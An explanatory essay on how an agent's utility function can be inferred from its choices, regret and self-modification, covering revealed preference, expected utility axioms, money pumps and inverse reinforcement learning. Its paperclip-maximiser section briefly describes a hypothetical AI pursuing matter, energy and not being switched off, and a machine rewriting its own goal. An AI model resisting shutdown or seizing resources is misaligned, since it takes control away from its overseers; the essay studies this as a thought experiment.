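# Identifying an agent's utility function from its behaviour, regret and self-modification

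## What does it mean to read preferences off behaviour?

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices. It is usually a person, but economists apply the same theory to firms and animals, and computer scientists apply it to software. For example, an economist might infer people's preferences from last year's purchases to predict what they will buy at next year's prices, and a program might infer a driver's goals from how they drive.

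Economists once largely agreed that people choose whatever gives them the most pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and wanted social scientists to work only with how people rank options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences by choices, without referring to mental states.

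Choices are useful evidence of preferences because anyone can observe them. But people also choose by mistake, out of inertia, or without knowing what they are getting, so an observer may also want to know what an agent regrets and what it approves of after reflecting on its preferences. These three kinds of evidence can conflict. If an agent can rewrite its own goals, all three may also point to a goal it adopted only recently.

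### The vocabulary

A preference is a ranking of one option above another that an observer attributes to an agent. A commuter's preference for the train over the bus is a fact about her, and it differs from the claim that the train is better, which might be true or false regardless of who is travelling.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. If the commuter ranks train above bus above car, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters when she is choosing between certainties. When her choices involve risk, such as between a fast train that may not come and a slow bus that will, the sizes of the gaps matter too. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to build a function whose gaps reflect how strongly she prefers one thing to another, though its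 zero point and unit remain arbitrary. The numbers represent her preferences, not her pleasure, and they can do so only if those preferences are consistent (she cannot also rank the car above the train).

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. The commuter's policy might be to take the train on ordinary days, take the bus during a strike, and stay at home in heavy snow. It covers heavy snow even if snow never falls, so a diary of her journeys, however long, records only part of it.

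In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which scores states and actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds a planner, the process that turns an agent's reward function into its policy. The planner may or may not be rational, and an observer sees at most the policy.

A terminal goal is something an agent values for its own sake, as a parent values a child's health. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which people file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they do care about. Behaviour often fits either description. A man who walks to work every morning may love walking or may be saving the fare. Giving him a free bus pass would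 help show which. If he takes the bus, walking was probably instrumental. If he keeps walking, the fare was not his only reason, but walking could still be instrumental, for example as a way to keep his weight down.

### Choice, regret and endorsement

Three tests of what an agent values compete.

- By the choice test, an agent prefers X to Y if it takes X when Y is available.
- By the regret test, a choice reflects what the agent values unless the agent later wishes, or states, that it had chosen otherwise.
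- By the endorsement test, an agent values what it still approves of after examining its own preferences.

Suppose a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes, wishes an hour later that she had not, and on reflection would rather be rid of the craving. She prefers cigarettes if we judge by her choice, but not if we judge by her regret or by her wish to lose the craving.

Economists call the result of the choice test a revealed preference. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. They see no reason to separate the two when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They trust the choice less when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because surveyed workers, on average, rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund. She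 may be confused about risk, in which case her choice is very weak evidence of how much risk she wants.

Their figures on pension enrolment are even harder to reconcile with the choice test. At four companies that changed the default in their savings plans, when employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were enrolled. Both groups were free to save or not. An observer who inferred preferences directly from enrolment would conclude that most employees prefer not to save, or that nearly all prefer to, depending on the default.

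Timing can make one person's choices conflict in the same way. Beshears and colleagues consider someone who gives everything after the present half weight. She can make an investment that loses her 4 units of utility immediately and gains her 6 one period later. In advance, it is worth −½·4 + ½·6 = 1 to her, so she plans to invest. On the day, it is worth −4 + ½·6 = −1, so she does not. Her choices reveal opposite preferences about the same investment, although the way she values things has not changed.

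The word "regret" has two senses in this literature. Felt regret is an agent's wish, or statement, that it had chosen otherwise. Psychologists usually tie it to self-blame and to a comparison with the option not taken, as Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*. When the chosen option turns out worse than expected, the standard term is disappointment. Someone who left her umbrella at home regrets it when it rains, while someone whose picnic is spoiled by rain is disappointed. The distinction is less firm than the theory suggests. In two scenario experiments with 336 participants each, Matarazzo and colleagues found that participants attributed high regret to a character whose choice was forced by circumstances, even when the outcome was good. This evidence is indirect, because participants were imagining another person's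 feelings, but it suggests that people can regret a decision without having made a mistake.

Performance regret is a quantity, and nobody has to feel it. It is the gap between the value an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved, by a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s),$$

where *s* is the starting state, *R* the reward function and *π* the policy the agent follows. The last term is the total reward that the agent can expect from following *π*, and the term before it is what the best possible policy would bring. A driver whose usual route takes 40 minutes when another would take 30 has a performance regret of 10 minutes, whether or not she ever hears of the other route. An investor who made the best available bet and lost may feel dreadful, and her performance regret is zero, because the formula compares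 expectations and ignores luck.

Felt regret is evidence that an observer can collect without knowing what the agent values. But the observer can calculate performance regret only after choosing a reward function, so the calculation cannot by itself show that the choice was right.

### Mental states or summaries of choices?

People who argue over these tests sometimes disagree about what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, illustrate the positions with an example. Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. Mentalists and behaviourists both accept this explanation, and both accept the standard theory, which represents the want by a utility function over outcomes and the belief by probabilities, and predicts the action with the highest expected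 utility.

On the mental-state view, which Dietrich and List hold, Franz's preference is a state of Franz that is as real as an electron and helped to cause the trip. On the choice-summary view, saying that Franz prefers coffee describes only a pattern in what he chooses or would choose, not a further state inside him. Economists often combine the choice-summary view with the claim that choices are the only admissible evidence about preferences, but one can accept either without the other. Dietrich and List give the example of archaeologists, who use old pots as evidence for theories about the people who used them.

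*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) sets out the two usual objections to the view that preferences are just summaries of choices. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly, so the observer has to know what she believed before inferring a preference from what she ate. The second objection is that, on this view, preferences cannot explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just a pattern of choosing it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" means "she chose it because she chose it", and economists who offer preferences as causal explanations have explained nothing.

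The choice-summary view is attractive because an economist can apply it without a theory of what goes on in anyone's head, and because the step from choices to preferences is short. Beck replies that functionalism has most of these advantages too. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of.

The objection from belief seems the stronger of the two. A defender could say that the summary should cover what Sam would choose if she were told what was on the spoon. That is a sensible repair, but it requires sorting her choices into informed and uninformed ones, which relies on facts about her beliefs.

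The forum post *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (tsvibt, 2022) distinguishes values that describe an agent's behaviour and inner workings well from an account of what determines those values and how they could be changed. This account is easy to give for a simple textbook agent, which contains a utility function, searches for actions that score well by it, and would behave differently if someone edited it. In humans, no component clearly plays that role. A description can fit everything an agent has done so far without showing whether the agent will rewrite itself so that the description no longer fits.

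### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known imaginary agent with an explicit goal is the paperclip maximiser, whose only terminal goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list, according to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early published version, in which a machine far more capable than any human turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it more exactly as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips, and whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts.

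The paperclip thought experiment was meant to show that great intelligence does not bring humanlike values with it. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, could go with more or less any terminal goal. The example also shows how a harmless-sounding goal can lead to alarming instrumental ones, since matter, energy and not being switched off are all useful for making paperclips. Many readers took the story to be about people who foolishly ask a machine for paperclips, but Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind, in which people give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one. If that can happen, the designers' instructions are weak evidence of what the machine values.

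The paperclip maximiser is useful for studying how to identify preferences because we stipulate its utility function. With people, Bostrom remarks, there is often no obvious way to identify a top goal, and they may not have one. He also argues that an agent with a clear top goal would generally not give it up, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. The machine in the next example appears to give up its top goal.

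### A machine that switches to staples

Suppose a machine has been making paperclips for some time. It could have used its wire equally well for staples, but it made paperclips every time. It then becomes able to rewrite its own goal, and it has enough wire left for 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 staples. Under option K, it keeps its goal, wastes a little wire and makes 800 paperclips and no staples. Under option S, it rewrites its goal to staples and makes 900 staples and no paperclips. The best possible policy would waste no wire, which gives the following figures for performance regret.

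| Option | Paperclips | Staples | Performance regret, scored in paperclips | Performance regret, scored in staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: keep the goal | 800 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| S: switch to staples | 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |

The machine picks S. Afterwards it reports no regret, and when someone asks it to examine its new goal, it approves.

Before the switch, the machine was repeatedly free to make either paperclips or staples from the wire, and it always made paperclips, which suggests that it preferred them. Every test applied after the switch suggests that it prefers staples. It took S when K was available, and it now makes staples when it could make paperclips. It does not regret its choice, and it endorses its current goal.

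Performance regret does not break the tie. S was the worst thing the machine could have done if we score it in paperclips, but close to perfect if we score it in staples. Scoring each option by its own goal doesn't help either, because S falls short by 100 staples and the other option by 200 paperclips, and these shortfalls have no common unit. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the same behaviour optimal but makes every regret ten times as large, so we can't conclude that S wins just because 100 is smaller than 200.

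It is also unclear how much weight the machine's later testimony deserves. A machine that wants staples has no reason to regret 800 paperclips it never made, and it would give the same cheerful answers however it had come to want staples. The choice of S is better evidence because the machine made it before the rewrite, but it has several possible explanations. Perhaps the machine valued paperclips only as a means to another goal, such as filling its customers' orders, and staples came to serve that goal better. Perhaps it did value paperclips for their own sake but misunderstood what S would do, as Sam misunderstood what was on her spoon. Or perhaps it valued paperclips for their own sake, understood S, and chose it by mistake.

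Someone who holds the choice-summary view may find little left to explain once they have said that the machine's choices favoured paperclips until the switch and have favoured staples since. On the mental-state view, one of the explanations may be true and the others false, but nothing observed so far shows which.

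## When does a record of choices fix a utility function?

An observer looking for the paperclip machine's utility function needs a way to turn its choices into numbers and a way to tell when no numbers fit those choices. Economists worked out both for shoppers, who are easy to study because we can tell from prices what else they could have bought with the same money.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, from 1938, is a consistency condition. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second at another time when she could have afforded the first. Samuelson hoped to derive the whole theory of demand from restrictions like this one, without mentioning utility. Beck recounts that the weak axiom gave Samuelson only part of the theory, and that he said he could not see why the missing part mattered. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived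 the rest from a stronger axiom, which rules out longer cycles as well as direct reversals. Samuelson then said that he had always wanted a theory with the full implications. The work that grew out of his attempt to avoid utility led economists to the exact conditions under which a utility function fits a record of choices.

### Testing a shopper's purchases

Suppose a shopper buys two goods. On Monday the first costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, and she buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2).

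| Day | Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each day she spent 10 on one bundle when the other would have cost 8. Monday's purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and Tuesday's reveals the opposite. If she always likes having more, no utility function fits both days, because each day she could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left to spend.

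If the bundles are swapped, she buys (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday. Each purchase costs her 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles and the contradiction disappears. One utility function that fits these choices is the product of the two quantities, because each day she bought the bundle with the highest product that 8 could buy at that day's prices.

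The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, which isn't always enough. Consider someone who buys one snack a day.

| Day | Apple | Banana | Carrot | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1p | 2p | 3p | Banana |
| 2 | 3p | 1p | 2p | Carrot |
| 3 | 2p | 3p | 1p | Apple |

She spends 2p a day, so each day one of the three snacks is too expensive. On the first day, her choice reveals that she prefers bananas to apples, on the second carrots to bananas, and on the third apples to carrots. Any two of these preferences are consistent, but all three form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them all.

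The generalised axiom of revealed preference, which Hal Varian named, forbids any such cycle in which at least one purchase cost strictly more than the alternative. It is slightly more lenient than Houthakker's axiom because it allows a shopper who is indifferent between two equally costly bundles to buy one today and the other tomorrow.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only condition needed. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, put it, a dataset of purchases fits a shopper who maximises a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no forbidden cycle. Afriat also showed how to build the function:

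$$u(x) = \min_t \left[\, U_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\right].$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the bundle she bought on occasion *t*, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the list of prices on that occasion, and *p<sub>t</sub>* · (*x* − *x<sub>t</sub>*) is how much more *x* would have cost than what she bought. *U<sub>t</sub>* is a score for the bundle she bought, and λ<sub>t</sub> is a positive weight that converts money into utility. If there are no forbidden cycles, we can choose the scores and weights so that the formula gives each *x<sub>t</sub>* the score *U<sub>t</sub>*. The function then fits her choices, because any bundle she could have afforded on occasion *t* cost no more than *x<sub>t</sub>* and so scores no more than *U<sub>t</sub>*.

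In the swapped example, if we set both weights to 1, the only requirement is that the two scores differ by at most 2. We can score (4, 2) at 1 and (2, 4) at 0, or the reverse, or give both the same score. All three functions fit her purchases, but each ranks the two bundles differently. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits a consistent record, and usually a great many do. Purchases at other prices would narrow the range.

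No finite record of purchases at fixed prices can show that she dislikes mixtures of bundles. If any increasing utility function fits the record, then Afriat's function does too, and it is always concave. Under a concave function, a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.

Real records often fail the test, and in 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly they fail. It is based on how much of her budget a shopper would have to be wasting for her choices to be consistent. In the contradictory example, the conflict disappears if we treat her as having only 8 of her 10 to spend, because each purchase then reveals at most a tie. Her efficiency score is therefore 0.8. The observer decides whether to read that as a utility function plus some carelessness or as no utility function at all.

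Even if an agent's choices are perfectly consistent, they may not reveal what she values. *Preference Discovery* models people who have stable preferences but must learn them through experience. Their choices become more consistent with some stable ranking, but that ranking may differ from their underlying one. A diner who has never tried aubergine might order with perfect consistency for years without discovering that it would have been her favourite.

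### Measuring the gaps with lotteries

To measure the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, an observer needs choices involving risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent who chooses between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the usual four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
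- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some lottery over A and C to B, and prefers B to some other lottery over A and C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance *p* of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance *p* of B, with C otherwise.

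If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Any other function *v* with this property has the form *v* = *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. So her preferences fix the function except for its scale and zero point.

Suppose a traveller would most like a week in Lisbon (A), then a week at the seaside (B), then a week at home (C). We are free to set A at 1 and C at 0. We offer her the seaside for certain or a lottery between Lisbon and home. At a 90% chance of Lisbon she takes the lottery, and at 50% she takes the seaside. We adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at 70%, then

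$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

If we had set Lisbon at 100 and home at 30, the seaside would have come out at 79, which is also seven-tenths of the way from home to Lisbon. Because of her indifference, every function that fits must put the seaside at seven-tenths, so only the scale and zero point remain free.

The number can be used to predict her other choices. If a separate test puts the utility of a camping trip at 0.2, an even chance of Lisbon or camping has a utility of 0.6, and she should choose the seaside over it. If she takes the gamble instead, she has broken an axiom, changed her mind, or misunderstood one of the offers.

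This is much more than Afriat's theorem offers, but 0.7 doesn't show why she answered as she did. She might like the seaside nearly as much as Lisbon, or she might like it only moderately and hate gambling. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so the number would be too.

An observer could also have found the missing common unit for paperclips and staples by offering the machine lotteries over both before it switched goals. If paperclips were its only terminal goal, it would have given up any number of staples for a slightly better chance of one more paperclip.

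### What did she think she was choosing?

The traveller's utility of 0.7 for the seaside depends on her believing the advertised odds. Suppose she suspects that the organisers are cheating and that her real chance of Lisbon is half what they claim. When she is indifferent at an advertised 70%, she is weighing the seaside against what she believes is a 35% chance, so the seaside's utility is 0.35, even though her choices are exactly the same as before.

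Daniel Hausman has pressed this kind of objection hardest. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman 2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. His well-known example, from a 2012 book, is Romeo, who is misinformed, as Sam was about the wasabi. Romeo could have lived with Juliet, but he kills himself because he believes that she is dead.

The outcome of a game depends partly on what the other player does, so no player can choose an outcome directly. But to write down a game, a theorist has to say how each player ranks the outcomes, including ones that player may never be able to choose between. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives a political example of the same gap between actions and outcomes. Someone who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government. He may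 think that staying out of it is dangerous.

Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory derives both an agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and her utilities from her preferences among bets. But it assumes that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. If she bets on rain when the prize is an umbrella, she may think rain is likely, or she may value umbrellas more when it rains. An observer has to rule out the second possibility before treating the bet as evidence of her belief.

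The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) offers a more modest repair. Thoma concedes that economists need a "limited mentalism" about options. They should describe options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, and can then go on treating preference as a matter of choice. On this approach, Romeo chose between death and a life without Juliet, and revealed a preference for death. This seems right about Romeo, and I doubt that any defender of revealed preference can concede less.

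To describe the options, an observer needs to know more than the agent's beliefs. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, though she would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks the weak axiom, because she chooses an apple over nothing in one case and nothing over the same apple in the other. She likes apples and dislikes taking the last one, so her choices make sense. But an observer who records only "apple" and "nothing" will find a contradiction, and the record doesn't show that "the last apple" should count as a separate option.

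Describing the options more finely resolves the dinner guest's apparent inconsistency and correctly shows that the guest made no mistake. But it can also hide real mistakes. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and is more likely to take the cake when the staff display it prominently. We could make Joe's choices consistent by listing "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" as separate options. Yet Joe probably doesn't care where the cake stands, and if he made a mistake, this description would hide it.

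Thoma draws the line by including a feature if the agent would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present. Beck objects that the natural explanation for such a difference is that the agent's preferences depend on the feature. If so, the rule requires the same information about her motives that it was supposed to do without. Thoma could answer that we can find such features by experiment, adding and removing apples without any theory of what motivates the guest. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't help with Joe. An experiment would show that the position of the cake affects his choice, but not whether he wants it at the front or merely notices it more there.

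Animals show similar effects, which good manners can't explain. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, discusses data in which a chooser picks B over A in more than half of trials when those are the only options, but picks A in more than half when C is also available. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan had reported irrational mate choice of this kind in túngara frogs. Adding a random error to each option's utility doesn't explain the reversal, because the chance that A beats both B and C can't exceed the chance that A beats B. Natenzon proposes limited sampling instead, and his subtitle suggests that the frogs may be rational. A frog with stable preferences but only partial information about its options could choose differently when a third option is added.

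### Should preference still mean choice?

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that these objections are a reason to keep reading preferences as choices. Once we describe options finely enough to make someone's choices consistent, her preferences have very detailed objects, such as coffee in the morning on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Hardly anyone has that in mind when pouring a cup. We would ordinarily explain her choice by saying that she wanted coffee, which is a much coarser mental state. So Thoma thinks we should treat the detailed preferences as a summary of choices and use the pattern to infer the coarser desires behind them.

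Her approach is also general, because one set of axioms covers choices people make by habit, on impulse and after long thought. Economists have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons.

Beck replies that a preference can be a mental state without being conscious. Suppose someone drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. The whole mechanism that produces this pattern could count as her preference, even if she never puts it into words. He adds that treating preferences this way helps us avoid wrong predictions. If we watch her only on ordinary days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit all the choices we see. But it misdescribes the mechanism, so it will wrongly predict that she drinks coffee before her next important meeting.

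This argument is less damaging than it looks, because Thoma's definition covers what an agent would choose as well as what she has chosen, so the always-coffee function is wrong on her view too. It is harder to say what justifies our beliefs about choices we haven't seen. Beck takes up an example from Francesco Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. They have made the same choice, but Tony would probably give if his neighbours did. We can predict that from Tony's regret, and Beck argues that the prediction makes sense only if the regret is evidence of what motivates him. I think Beck is right. Someone who counts hypothetical choices as part of a preference still needs evidence about them, and some of that evidence will come from mental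 states.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to the charge that revealed preference explanations are circular. She argues that the charge rests on a mistaken view of explanation, and that defenders of revealed preference should adopt a unificationist view, on which a theory explains by bringing many phenomena under a few general patterns. A utility function that covers thousands of purchases might well explain them in this sense. It would be less help in determining what Tony wanted, since not giving to the fair fits his pattern and Vince's equally well.

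### Would a capable agent have to be consistent?

Everything so far has depended on the agent satisfying the axioms, or coming close. Some writers on AI, including Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky, have inspired an argument that sufficiently capable agents will do so. If the argument were sound, we could assume in advance that a highly capable machine had a utility function.

The argument starts from a trick called a money pump. The snack buyer prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. Suppose she would pay at least 1p to swap any snack for one she prefers. She starts with an apple, and a trader gives her a banana for the apple and 1p. He then gives her a carrot for the banana and 1p, and an apple for the carrot and 1p. She now has an apple again and is 3p poorer. After a thousand rounds she has lost £30.

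Bales applies the argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to ours. The first premise is that a trader could exploit an agent that violated any of the four axioms by offering it trades that guarantee a loss. The second is that highly capable systems won't be exploitable in this way. The conclusion is that these systems will satisfy the axioms and so behave as if they maximise expected utility. Bales rejects both premises and also argues that the conclusion would be uninformative without further assumptions.

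He objects to the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same amount to remove a 0.01% risk or a still smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so there is no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales suggests that a system designed to prevent suffering might behave this way if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

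If an agent's preferences violate continuity, an observer can't represent them by giving each outcome a single number. The method that put the seaside at 0.7 relies on finding odds at which the agent is indifferent, and there are none for an agent that won't risk C at any odds. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, B would have to score at least as high as every probability below 1. That would make B equal to A, although the agent prefers A. Bales notes that formal models of such agents exist, but he worries that they constrain behaviour too little to be of much use in prediction.

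Completeness is also disputed. Suppose an agent can't rank a trip to Lisbon against a new bicycle, whether or not the trip comes with a £1 charge, but prefers the trip without the charge. It starts with the free trip, swaps it for the bicycle because it has no preference against doing so, and then swaps the bicycle for the trip with the charge, losing £1 for nothing. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that this doesn't show that capable agents must have complete preferences, because an agent can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the free trip, it would keep the bicycle.

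Bales suspects, though he doesn't try to settle the matter, that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose of modelling how AI systems behave. Thornley asks instead whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. It seems to me that Thornley's rule blocks this particular pump but makes the agent's choices hard to interpret. The agent might accept the trip with the charge in place of the bicycle on one occasion and refuse it on another, depending on what it had turned down earlier, so its choices would look inconsistent to an observer who recorded only the current offer.

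An observer can sometimes tell that an agent has incomplete preferences by adding a small bonus to one of the options. If the agent is indifferent between the trip and the bicycle, adding £1 to either should make it choose that one. If the £1 makes no difference whichever option it is added to, the agent probably can't rank the two. The observer can then, at best, find a set of utility functions, some of which score the bicycle higher and some the trip, and attribute a preference only where all of them rank the options the same way.

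Bales begins his case against the second premise, that capable systems won't be exploitable, with company boards. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but by majority vote the board will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Many companies let their boards decide this way despite fierce competition. He also cites evidence that many nonhuman animals come close to satisfying the axioms while humans break them in various ways, so greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency. Bales admits that these points are only suggestive. A board is several people sharing a decision, and a single machine may be under different pressures.

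His argument that consistency may not be worth its drawbacks is stronger. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to exploit the agent can usually do so by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the market, and satisfying the axioms protects against none of these. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail, and designers could spend the effort that consistency takes on making the system better at something else. An agent with circular preferences would also have to give up one of them to make itself or its successor consistent.

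Bales concludes that capable systems face some pressure to behave roughly like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a real danger. This helps an observer predict a system's ordinary trades. It gives much less reason to extend the same utility function to situations the system has never faced, where we would most like to rely on one.

The snack buyer looked inconsistent because we treated an apple as the same thing throughout. Bales points out that we could instead distinguish snacks by when she gets them. Perhaps she values a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. If so, she paid a penny each time for something she wanted more, and her behaviour maximises a utility function. A similar trick works for any behaviour, so learning that an agent acts as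 if it maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour unless we restrict which utility functions it might have. Bales suggests that restrictions might come from current AI techniques, if future systems descend from them, and from general reasons to expect fairly simple utility functions.

The same trick works on the paperclip machine. If its options are just paperclips and staples, its choices before and after the switch violate the weak axiom. If we date the options, a single utility function that scores paperclips higher until the switch and staples higher afterwards fits the whole record. On that description, the machine never changed its goal, and option S was its best choice. Nothing in its choices counts against this description. An observer who finds the dated function absurd must be assuming something about which goals a machine is likely to have, and needs evidence other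 than the machine's choices to support that assumption.

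## Can behaviour alone tell goals from mistakes?

An observer could say that the paperclip machine's utility function changed on the day of the switch, which makes the machine rational throughout. Or the observer could say that its goal has always been paperclips, and that choosing option S and making every staple since were mistakes. Both accounts fit everything the machine has done. To choose between them, the observer has to know how good the machine is at achieving its goals, which is hard to judge without already knowing what those goals are.

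Machine-learning researchers face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this method with dynamic discrete choice, which economists use for the same purpose. Researchers in both fields assume that people act to maximise the total reward they expect over time, given their beliefs.

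This assumption can work well. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on the estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

Nobody chooses perfectly, so researchers usually allow for noise. Under the standard model, noisy rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone eats cake rather than fruit on nine evenings out of ten, the model puts the value of cake above that of fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2. If she eats cake on 99 evenings out of 100, the gap grows to about 4.6. An observer using this model will therefore mistake a very regular weakness for a very strong preference. Armstrong and Mindermann make this criticism more generally, arguing that people depart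 from rationality systematically and that repeated mistakes distort the inference.

The noise has two interpretations. Economists typically assume that she always chooses the best option, so on the tenth evening something the observer couldn't see, such as a stomach ache, must have made fruit the best choice. Armstrong and Mindermann treat noisy rationality as a form of imperfect planning, so on their view choosing fruit was a mistake. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about the unseen factors, the economists' model gives the same choice probabilities as the noisy-rationality model used in machine learning.

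### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They consider the easiest case for the observer, who knows the agent's whole policy and how the world responds to every action, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

They treat the planner as a function *p* from reward functions to policies, which contains all of the agent's habits, biases and lapses. An explanation of a policy π is a pair (*p*, *R*), a planner and a reward function, for which *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes two lines:

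1. Let *p* be the planner that gives out π whatever reward function goes in.
2. Then *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*.

This planner is obviously a strange one, since it ignores what the agent wants. But to reject it, an observer needs some view about which planners are plausible, and the agent's behaviour doesn't supply one. The same gap appears if the observer tries to work with probabilities. The probability of seeing the policy, if the reward function is *R*, is

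$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and the observer can't calculate it without first deciding how likely each planner is.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for a belief about an agent's rationality or values that cannot come from observing its behaviour. They compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

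### Someone who runs and eats cake

Consider a woman who runs every morning, when she could rest, and eats cake every evening, when she could eat fruit. Most people would guess that she values her health and is weak in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of explanation, which they call degenerate. They can construct all three mechanically from any policy:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. Nothing matters to her, and she runs and eats cake regardless.
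- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.
- The greedy explanation with both signs reversed. She gets −1 for doing what she does, and her planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

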